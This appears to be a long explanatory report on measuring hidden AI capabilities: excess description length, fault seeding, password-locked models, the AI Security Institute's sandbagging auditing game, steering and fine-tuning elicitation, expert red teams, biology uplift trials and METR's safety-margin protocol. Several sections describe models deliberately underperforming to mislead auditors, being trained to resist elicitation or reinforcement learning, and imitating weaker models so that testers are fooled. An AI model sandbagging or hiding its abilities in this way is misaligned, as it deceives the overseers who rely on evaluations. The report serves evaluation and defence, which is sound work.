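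Testers can reduce this risk by training on tasks that differ from those in the test. But the greater the difference, the weaker Redwood's first claim becomes, because the model may underperform only on the test tasks. Testers can also use the amount of training needed to judge whether they revealed a skill or taught it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of this. They point out that a hidden skill and a missing one can produce identical scores before training. Their method records how badly the model predicts each training answer just before learning from it, and subtracts how badly the finished model predicts new answers:

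EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th training example and L is the finished model's average loss on examples it has not seen. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It estimates how much useful information the model took from the data.

Suppose a model starts by guessing the answers to yes-or-no questions, at a loss of 1 bit each, and after training on 1,000 examples has a loss of 0.1 bits. If its loss drops to that level after ten examples, its EDL is 10 × 0.9, or 9 bits. If its loss falls steadily over all 1,000, it averages 0.55 bits, which is 0.45 above the final loss, and the EDL is 1,000 × 0.45, or 450 bits. The model ends with the same loss in both cases, but in the second it needed 50 times as much information. In the first case, it probably had most of the skill before training.

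Donoway and colleagues use simple mathematical models to explain why revealing a skill can take so little training. If someone asks what 2 + 2 is, "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct answers. A model may be able to give either, and one example can show which kind the questioner wants. Teaching a skill made up of many separate facts takes many more examples. If there are 100 facts and each training example covers one at random, the model needs an average of about 520 examples to see them all.

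Experiments have found large differences of this kind. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measured the performance gap between models straight after their initial training and the same models after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. For comparison, gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters. *Bits That Count* (2026) measured EDL across several model families and found that revealing a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of a model's maximum performance.

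These results help explain successes after training, but a failure still does not set an upper bound on what the model can do. If training teaches the model nothing that generalises, EDL is close to zero, whether the skill is absent or the training method was unsuitable. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so the same model and data can give different values. A quick early improvement may only mean that the model has learned the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

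### Which question matters for which risk

If attackers can download a model or steal its parameters, the developer needs to know how much money, data and expertise they would need to reveal a hidden skill or teach a new one. A hidden skill is the more urgent problem because many more people could unlock it. Teaching a skill may require data that only a specialist can assemble. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to build some of their biology datasets, so their fine-tuned model may overstate what a novice could achieve alone. But a novice would no longer need that expertise if a specialist published the data or the trained model.

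If the model stays on the developer's servers and users can't fine-tune it, they can't use a skill that it would have to be taught. But someone may later find a prompt or scaffold that brings out a skill the model already has. A success after heavy training may exaggerate this risk, because the training may have taught the skill. A failure after the same training is more reassuring than a failure after prompting alone, provided that Redwood's three claims hold and the training did not damage the model's other abilities. So a tester can train heavily first, and measure how little training would have been enough only if the model succeeds.

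A model can sandbag only on tasks it can already do. Success after training on thousands of demonstrations is weak evidence of sandbagging, since the demonstrations may have taught the model the task. If a handful of examples is enough to produce strong performance, the original score understated the model's ability, but this doesn't show that the model underperformed deliberately. It may have misunderstood the task.

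## Planting hidden capabilities to measure how often elicitation finds them

When fine-tuning fails to bring out a skill, the tester needs to know how often it would have worked on a model that had the skill. Software testers had a similar problem in the early 1970s, because they couldn't count the bugs they missed. One solution was fault seeding, which meant planting known bugs in a program and seeing what share of them the testers found. Harlan Mills of IBM was among the first to use it.

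Suppose someone plants S bugs, and the testers find s of them along with n real ones. If the testers find both kinds at the same rate, then n/N = s/S, where N is the number of real bugs in the program, and so

N = n × S / s.

Testers who find 15 of 20 planted bugs have a detection rate of 75%. If they also find 30 real bugs, those are about three quarters of the total, so the program began with about 40 real bugs and about 10 remain.

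The estimate is rough when few bugs are planted. If testers find 15 out of 20, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 51% to 91% (at 95% confidence), which puts the number of real bugs between 33 and 59. In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted bugs and 219 real ones, which gives an estimate of 300 real bugs and a narrower range of about 270 to 350.

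The formula also assumes that planted bugs are as easy to find as real ones. If the testers in the first example find only half of the real bugs, the 30 they found come from a total of 60, and 30 remain instead of 10. Gerald Weinberg suggested planting bugs to train and motivate programmers, an idea he took from air-defence radar, where fake aircraft kept the operators alert. He conceded that real bugs are harder to imitate than real aircraft.

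The evidence on this assumption is mixed. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* planted one error at a time in 17 programs that did the same job, making 408 versions. Some planted errors were extremely hard to find and others were not. The programs' own errors varied in the same way, which gives the assumption some support. In a later study, hand-planted bugs were harder to detect than real ones. In another, automatically injected bugs clustered on the program's main path, where tests are more likely to reach them.

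The estimate of N doesn't help when a capability test has found nothing, because with n = 0 the formula gives zero no matter how poor the testers are. The ratio s/S is still useful because it estimates the test's power, which determines how much a failed search should lower the probability that the model has the capability.

### Locking a skill behind a password

Researchers can hide a language model's skill by training the model to show it only when the prompt contains a password. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues introduced these password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned each model on good answers to prompts with the password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. After this training, the locked model answered prompts without the password about as badly as the weaker model did.

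The researchers can measure the model's true ability by supplying the password. They then try to elicit the skill without it and calculate how much of the hidden performance they recovered:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

A model that scores 30% when locked, 70% with the password and 62% after elicitation has a recovery of 80%, which is different from a power of 80%. An elicitation method that recovers 80% of the gap in every such model will find the capability every time if the danger threshold is a score of 60%, but will miss it every time if the threshold is 65%. To estimate power, testers need to count how many of a set of locked models they push past the threshold.

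Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models with about seven billion parameters on tasks that included writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned them, without the password, on demonstrations of good answers from another source. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. On the code explanations, the score stayed well below what the model achieved with the password, even after many demonstrations, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.

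The quality of the demonstrations limited how much ability the locked models recovered. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their true ability, and more demonstrations didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, because Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

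Fine-tuning on one kind of problem often unlocked others. For example, training on one category of mathematical problem recovered as much performance as training on all of them. Unlocking one skill often unlocked others even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. In one version, they sampled 640 answers from the model, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code, where the locked model still got some answers right. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model, like the weak model it imitated, rarely answered correctly. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can also train models to hold back under reinforcement learning.

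### The Elicitation Game and later attempts on its models

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their locks against clever prompts, so their models were poorly suited to measuring how well prompting works. For *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made models that were harder to unlock by using circuit breaking, a form of training that diverts a model's internal activity from its normal course. They compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on these models and on ordinary password-locked ones.

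Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that, in tests by Hofstätter and colleagues, prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on a code-writing task, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got a different ranking with the same two kinds of lock. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, they tested several methods on four locked versions of the model Mistral, two made from the base model and two from the version trained to follow instructions. The table gives each method's accuracy. Guessing on four-option questions would score 25%.

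| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

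The last row is the paper's own method, which trains only a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It picks the heads whose links to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms.

A tester who counted a score of 50% as finding the skill would have found it in three of the four models by writing the start of the answer, in two by giving solved examples, and in one by ordinary fine-tuning. A detection rate depends on the kind of lock as well as the method. Solved examples, for instance, worked well on both password-locked models but barely beat guessing on the circuit-broken ones.

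Fine-tuning may have done poorly because it used too few demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues were interested in small training sets, and compared four demonstrations with sixteen in another part of the study, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds to unlock multiple-choice skills. Fine-tuning results were also unstable. On the password-locked base model, full fine-tuning averaged 28% over five trials with a standard deviation of 17 points, so a tester who ran it once could have got a very different score.

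Le and colleagues partly overturned the earlier negative result on steering. The original method added a fixed push to the model's internal activity. Le and colleagues instead found the direction in which this activity differs between honest and underperforming runs, and set the model's position along it to the honest value. In one small model, the locked state lay at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until the setting was about 60% of the way from locked to unlocked, then rose sharply. A push that stops short of that point has almost no effect, which may be why ordinary steering failed.

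Their method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on science questions for eleven password-locked models. On models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral but only 44% for Gemma 2. It did not restore coherent text in circuit-broken models.

This success may not carry over to a model with an unknown skill. The method needs a few examples of what happens inside the model when it is not holding back, which researchers can get from a password-locked model by supplying the password. Someone testing a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden skill or which of its answers are honest. In addition, a direction that worked on models fine-tuned to underperform didn't work on models prompted to underperform. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) adds that a bad actor who understood such mechanisms could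 train a model to resist this kind of intervention.

### The AI Security Institute's auditing game

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, adds a difficulty because the low score may look natural. A developer might train a model to hide capabilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. A model might also underperform deliberately without being instructed to, as Niyigaba and colleagues note some have done in controlled experiments.

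*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game the AI Security Institute ran between two of its teams to find out whether testers could recognise a sandbagging model. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how many were sandbagging.

Two of the five were sandbagging. Both were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the red team had trained to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless a password was present. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges. Oak's password was two-space indentation, instead of the usual four, in the list of available tools.

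The other three were decoys. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look larger than it was.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three decoys as sandbagging and concluding that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The red team had trained Cedar to match a weaker model's probabilities for every possible next token, so its mistakes looked just like that model's. The blue team found Yew's mistakes suspicious because it expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better.

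Prompting misled the team most. They tried sixteen system prompts (standing instructions placed before a task), including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Some of the benign models improved more than Cedar did. The team also used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes gave high readings for Cedar across many tests, but they also gave high readings for Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

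In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on one correct demonstration of a test raised Cedar's score above the level it reached with its password. The team now correctly identified Cedar and cleared Maple, but it wrongly cleared Oak, and it judged only two of the five models correctly. It had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges, and training Oak on other tests had not changed its results on those challenges.

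Taylor and colleagues later did that training and raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training must have improved the model beyond unlocking what the red team had hidden. Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and most models scored almost perfectly on noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because the opponent always replied the same way and they could copy the moves. The blue team therefore couldn't tell from an improvement after training whether a model had been sandbagging.

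Someone who wants an upper limit on capability can tolerate this confusion, because the higher score counts regardless of what caused the lower one. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test itself to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't detect it. Detection is still useful because, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out, sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour.

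Training Cedar and Oak to stop refusing requests did not raise either model's scores, although it had worked on locked models in earlier studies. According to Taylor and colleagues, those studies often used training examples much closer to the test. A developer that limits its tests to a helpful-only model could therefore miss a capability that one demonstration of the right task would reveal.

### How far the detection rate carries over

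The auditing game supports training on the test itself, but gives only a very rough estimate of how often this finds a hidden skill. Training on one demonstration brought out the skill in both sandbagging models of the final game. Two successes out of two rule out only detection rates below about 22%, at 95% confidence. To show a detection rate of 98%, the rate needed to bring a 30% prior probability below 1%, testers would have to find the skill in about 150 planted models without a miss. The skills would also have to be locked in different ways, or the results would not be independent.

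Even a precise rate would apply only to planted skills, which are probably easier to find than natural ones. A password lock can be a simple switch. Greenblatt and colleagues also usually trained the model to perform well on the task before hiding the skill, which may make it easier to elicit than a skill the model was never specifically trained on. In a small experiment, models they locked during initial training rather than afterwards took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock.

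Elicitation can also succeed because of the way researchers planted the underperformance. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, models received system prompts instructing them to sandbag. Some training methods restored their performance by weakening their ability to follow system prompts in general. Such training would not help with a model that underperforms for some other reason.

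Other differences make planted skills harder to find. The red team designed Cedar and Oak to defeat the blue team, whereas most ordinary elicitation failures involve no adversary. Training also gave Cedar and Oak the rule for when to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that sandbags on its own initiative would probably have to work out when and how to do it, and testers might see this in its written reasoning.

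Password locks also cover just one source of the elicitation gap, because they are designed so that some prompt brings out the full skill without new tools or a larger token budget. The rate at which testers open such locks doesn't measure how often they would miss a capability that depends on a debugger or a budget of 50 million tokens, as in the Naptime and AISI experiments. To measure that, researchers would need to take models they know can do a task with a better setup and see whether testers who don't know the setup find it.

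Planted skills are most informative when testers miss them. Before relying on a negative result, a developer could lock a related skill in a copy of the model and give its testers both the copy and the original, without saying which is which. If the testers can't recover a skill the developer knows is there, their failure to find a dangerous skill in the original is weak evidence that it is absent.

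## Expert red teams and human trials

A developer can also judge how much a failed search shows by comparing the testers with the attackers it is worried about. If the testers have more skill, time and equipment than an attacker would, and still can't get a model to do something dangerous, the attacker would probably fail too. Developers therefore use red teams, groups of experts who play the part of attackers.

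### Comparing testers with attackers

Whether a red team can stand in for an attacker depends on labour and skills. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors compared with lone attackers. In a month, 100 people work about 16,000 hours, roughly what one person works in eight years, and they can share what they learn.

Adding people can't always make up for a lack of time, though. A hundred people can't finish an eight-week laboratory procedure in two weeks, and red teams seldom have long. In a 2026 post for METR, researcher Luca Righetti writes that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Ho and Berg point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) that real attackers may also be more motivated and persistent than study participants.

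The comparison may fail altogether when the attacker is a state, because a government can employ more specialists than any developer can hire. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states may gain less from AI in relative terms, since they can already do so much. But a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff, proprietary data and automated laboratories. A red team of recent graduates could find a model useless for their own attempts and still learn little about what it would add to a state programme.

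Open-weight models pose a different problem because far more people can search for dangerous capabilities than any red team could include. Suppose each person who tries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to make a model do something dangerous. A red team of 100 people would miss it about 90% of the time (0.999^100). If a million people downloaded the model and tried, about 1,000 would find it, and if any of them published the method, others could use it too.

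New methods also appear after the test. Redwood notes that a red team can read the same publications as a lone attacker, so it keeps its advantage as scaffolds and training methods improve, provided the developer has it test again.

### The finding on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic needed testers who could stand in for expert attackers when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. It already treated the model as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons to people with basic technical training. Anthropic still had to determine whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the very scarce specialists needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. It concluded that such a team could not, based mostly on red-teaming exercises in which the model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance.

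Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached this threshold, but objected that the conclusion rested on so few people. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on how much the model would help with chemical weapons. If three unfavourable verdicts are treated as three failed attempts, the formula for repeated failures allows up to 63% of similar experts to reach a different verdict. This calculation is crude because experts can also explain what the model got wrong, which is more informative than a verdict alone. But three people can't cover every speciality that a state programme could draw on.

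The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in an automated test of the model's ability to analyse and design RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had received two to ten times as many resources, and asked Anthropic to raise the model's budget or show how its score changed with the budget. They were more concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside testers a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks.

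### How to read a trial that finds no effect

Red-team findings depend heavily on the judgement of the people involved. An uplift trial instead compares two groups doing the same tasks. Researchers randomly assign some people to work with a model and others to work without it, usually with ordinary internet access. The uplift is how much the model improves the first group's performance.

A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that the model gives no uplift, although readers often conclude that it does. It means only that the results would not be surprising if the model made no difference. To find an upper bound on the uplift, the reader needs the confidence interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the results. Its upper end is the largest effect the trial has not ruled out.

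Suppose ten people attempt a task with a model and ten without it, and two succeed in each group. The success rates are identical, so their ratio is 1. If a of n₁ people succeed with the model and c of n₂ without it, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio R is

R × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂)).

Here the square root is about 0.89, so the interval runs from 1/5.8 to 5.8. The true success rates could be 8% without the model and 40% with it, a fivefold uplift, and the two groups could still have had the same number of successes by chance. With 100 people in each group and 20 successes in each, the interval narrows to 0.57 to 1.74. Neither trial finds a significant difference, but only the larger one rules out a doubling of the success rate.

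In an early trial, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a 2023 language model, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). That p-value, the figure researchers often use to summarise a null result, doesn't show how large an effect RAND could have missed.

A developer could avoid the problem by deciding before the trial how much uplift it would accept, then clearing the model only if the whole interval lay below that limit. Drug trials use a similar rule, called non-inferiority, to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. If the limit were a threefold uplift, the 20-person trial would be inconclusive, but the developer could clear the model based on the 200-person trial.

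Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, also want researchers to fix their criteria in advance. The framework, which Amazon developed with outside specialists, sets minimum and maximum levels of training for participants, the stages of an attack that a study must cover, and the rule for deciding whether uplift is "material". But it counts uplift as material only if the effect is both large and statistically significant, so a small or noisy trial is more likely to end without confirmed uplift, even if the model is dangerous. In Amazon's own study, expert graders sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's in all four fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological field. How reassuring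 the results are for the other three depends on how large an effect the study could rule out.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals and using a significance level of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new causal claims. The stricter level guards against false claims that AI has an effect, but it makes real effects easier to miss, which is usually the worse mistake in a test for danger. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 level has only about a 50% chance at 0.005.

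### The 2025 laboratory trial of novices

The nonprofit Active Site and Righetti ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician assigned 77 to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests.

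The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with low-risk materials in a fully equipped laboratory, without written protocols or help from staff. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

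Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the upper end of that interval corresponds to a rate of about 17% with a model.

The interval is wide for a trial of 153 people because only nine of them succeeded. In the formula above, the terms for the successes (1/4 and 1/5) are far larger than those for the group sizes (1/77 and 1/76), so extra participants would have narrowed the interval only by adding successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the rule for updating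 on a failed search, the null result multiplies the odds in favour of a doubling by about 0.64, which is weak evidence against it, and the odds in favour of a tripling by 0.27.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that there was probably no large effect, and warns that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes among participants with access to models would have put their group ahead.

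Other measures favoured the group with the models, which did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated an uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

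The result surprised the experts and skilled forecasters surveyed, who had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with a model. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain all of the change. They expected a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

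### Novice users and outdated models

The participants in this trial were meant to resemble attackers, whereas a red team is supposed to outdo them. The trial therefore measured what novices got out of the models, which may be much less than the models could provide. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models, yet 40% of those with access to one never gave it an image, such as a photograph of their cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. An average over 77 people could also hide a large benefit to a few, and the risk may depend on whether just a few attackers succeed.

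*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, puts only part of the blame on the novices. The analysis looked at one step in the DNA task, choosing the right pieces from a supplied set, which requires no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of them correct, and their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones.

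Of the 56 people, 12 completed the task, a success rate of 21%. But only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual part alone could be as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway.

This matters because better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can make up for poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and coped better with poorly written prompts. The trial's interval gives an upper bound for novices using models from mid-2025, and that bound may be too low for later models. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) likewise warn biosecurity specialists against relying on inexperience as a defence. They argue that the simplest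 route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

### Trials on paper and on screen

Trials without laboratory work have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. The effect is clear, although answering questions on a screen is very different from carrying out a procedure.

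When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4, it ran a trial that came closer to the problem an attacker faces. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts scored the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports much higher scores and substantially fewer critical failures among people who had Claude. In their comparison of published trials, Gupta and colleagues report that the average score was 2.53 times that of the internet-only group with Opus 4, and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

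Ho and Berg found it hard to tell what those ratios meant. Anthropic had said that a fivefold uplift would indicate significant additional risk, but the internet group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would need a score of 125%. If 100% is the maximum, no model could have given more than a fourfold uplift or reached the threshold. The threshold may make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of scores or the scoring rubric. Anthropic did not treat the result as reassuring and released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

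A small laboratory trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 had a similar ceiling. Eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and Anthropic saw no sign of uplift. But everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people think, but not as strong evidence for or against uplift. In the 2025 trial, by contrast, the core tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed with or without a model. A trial can best detect uplift if the internet-only group succeeds often enough to be measured but still has room to improve.

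### Tests that a model can still fail

Developers can't run a trial for every release, so they rely heavily on benchmarks. In June 2025 Ho and Berg examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies. Four had apparently published nothing about such tests. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on such a benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because answering questions is much easier than making a weapon.

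A low score is reassuring only if anyone able to do the dangerous task could also pass the test. Ho and Berg give reasons to doubt that this holds for ProtocolQA, the error-finding test on which o3 scored below the experts. Its designers inserted the errors into published protocols, so the errors may not resemble real ones, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol. A model might therefore fail ProtocolQA and still be useful to an attacker, which weakens any reassurance OpenAI took from o3's score.

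The test also has to be hard enough that a model without the dangerous capability would fail it. Otherwise, a pass doesn't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. In his METR post, Righetti makes this his main complaint about the biology benchmarks. Companies could use them to help rule out risks while models did worse than human experts. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The questions were hard, with the experts averaging about 22%, but once models had passed that level, the benchmark could no longer clearly rule out a dangerous capability.

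RAND has since found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer distinguish one model from another, but a group of harder ones still does (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*). Recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risks, so developers may not be able to rely on models failing those tasks for long.

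Righetti proposes running large trials alongside the benchmarks, perhaps twice a year. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, but a team of four spent more than a year on it, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Under his proposal, developers would keep using benchmarks for each release and use the trials to check what the scores mean. If a trial later showed a large uplift, the developer would tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. Righetti accepts a few months of higher risk, provided that misuse in that time is unlikely and the developer can still restrict the model.

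## Safety margins between the measured score and the danger threshold

Expert testers and human trials miss some of what a model can do, and no developer can repeat them for every version it trains. A developer can allow for this by acting before a model's measured score reaches the danger threshold. The distance it keeps is the safety margin. In its simplest form, the rule is that a developer may treat a model as below the threshold only if

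measured score + elicitation allowance + training allowance < threshold.

The elicitation allowance covers what other people might get out of the same model with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning, and the training allowance covers improvements the developer might make to the model before testing it again.

Suppose the threshold is 60% on some test and a model scores 35%. If better elicitation might add 15 points and further training 5, the total is 55% and the developer can carry on. If better elicitation might add 25 points instead, the total is 65%, and the developer has to treat the model as dangerous even though nobody has seen it score above 35%. The measured score is also uncertain, so a cautious tester adds these margins to the upper end of its confidence interval.

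Percentages are a poor unit for safety margins. Project Zero's tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.05 to 1.00 on one set of tasks, and covering that increase would have required a margin of 0.95, nearly the whole scale. Developers need a scale that extends well beyond what current models can do, and on which similar improvements raise the score by similar amounts.

### METR's 2024 protocol

In 2024 METR tried to provide such a scale by publishing an example protocol for models that might carry out harmful tasks on their own, for instance after someone stole a copy. METR wanted a test that a small team could run in about a month for a few million dollars.

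The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each level after that covers tasks four times as long. Level 2 includes fixing a faulty server, level 4 includes replicating a machine-learning paper, and level 6 includes writing a worm that turns a network of computers into a botnet. The tester averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages together to get a total, L. The time horizon in hours is then

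H = 4^L / 60.

Two of METR's own examples show how this works.

| Time the task takes a person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 4–15 minutes | 0.94 | 0.7 |
| 15–60 minutes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1–4 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4–16 hours | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 16–64 hours | 0 | 0.3 |
| 64–256 hours | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total (L) | 3.34 | 3.7 |
| Time horizon (H) | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

For Model A, 4^3.34 is about 102 minutes, or 1.7 hours. In the simplest case, a model passes every task in the three lowest levels and fails everything else. Its total is 3, and 4^3 is 64 minutes, which is about where its successes stop. For a real model, failures on short tasks offset successes on long ones.

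Adding one to L multiplies H by four, so an allowance that a tester would add in levels becomes a multiplier in hours. If the threshold is 16 hours, Model A's horizon is about one-ninth of it. If better elicitation could triple that horizon and further training could double it, the adjusted horizon is about 10 hours, still below the threshold. If better elicitation could instead raise it fivefold, with the same doubling from training, the adjusted horizon is about 17 hours, which is above the threshold.

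Model B's horizon is under three hours, yet it succeeds on a fifth of the tasks that take a person about a month. An attacker who can try again and needs only one success would care more about that success rate than about the horizon. A developer that uses H as its threshold should also look at the success rates on the longest tasks.

METR's rule for repeated runs puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose the developer's safety case depends on 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, but after one run of each task the 95% interval includes the threshold. The developer can either treat the model as above the threshold or keep rerunning all the tasks until the whole interval lies below it, with a correction for stopping as soon as the result looks good.

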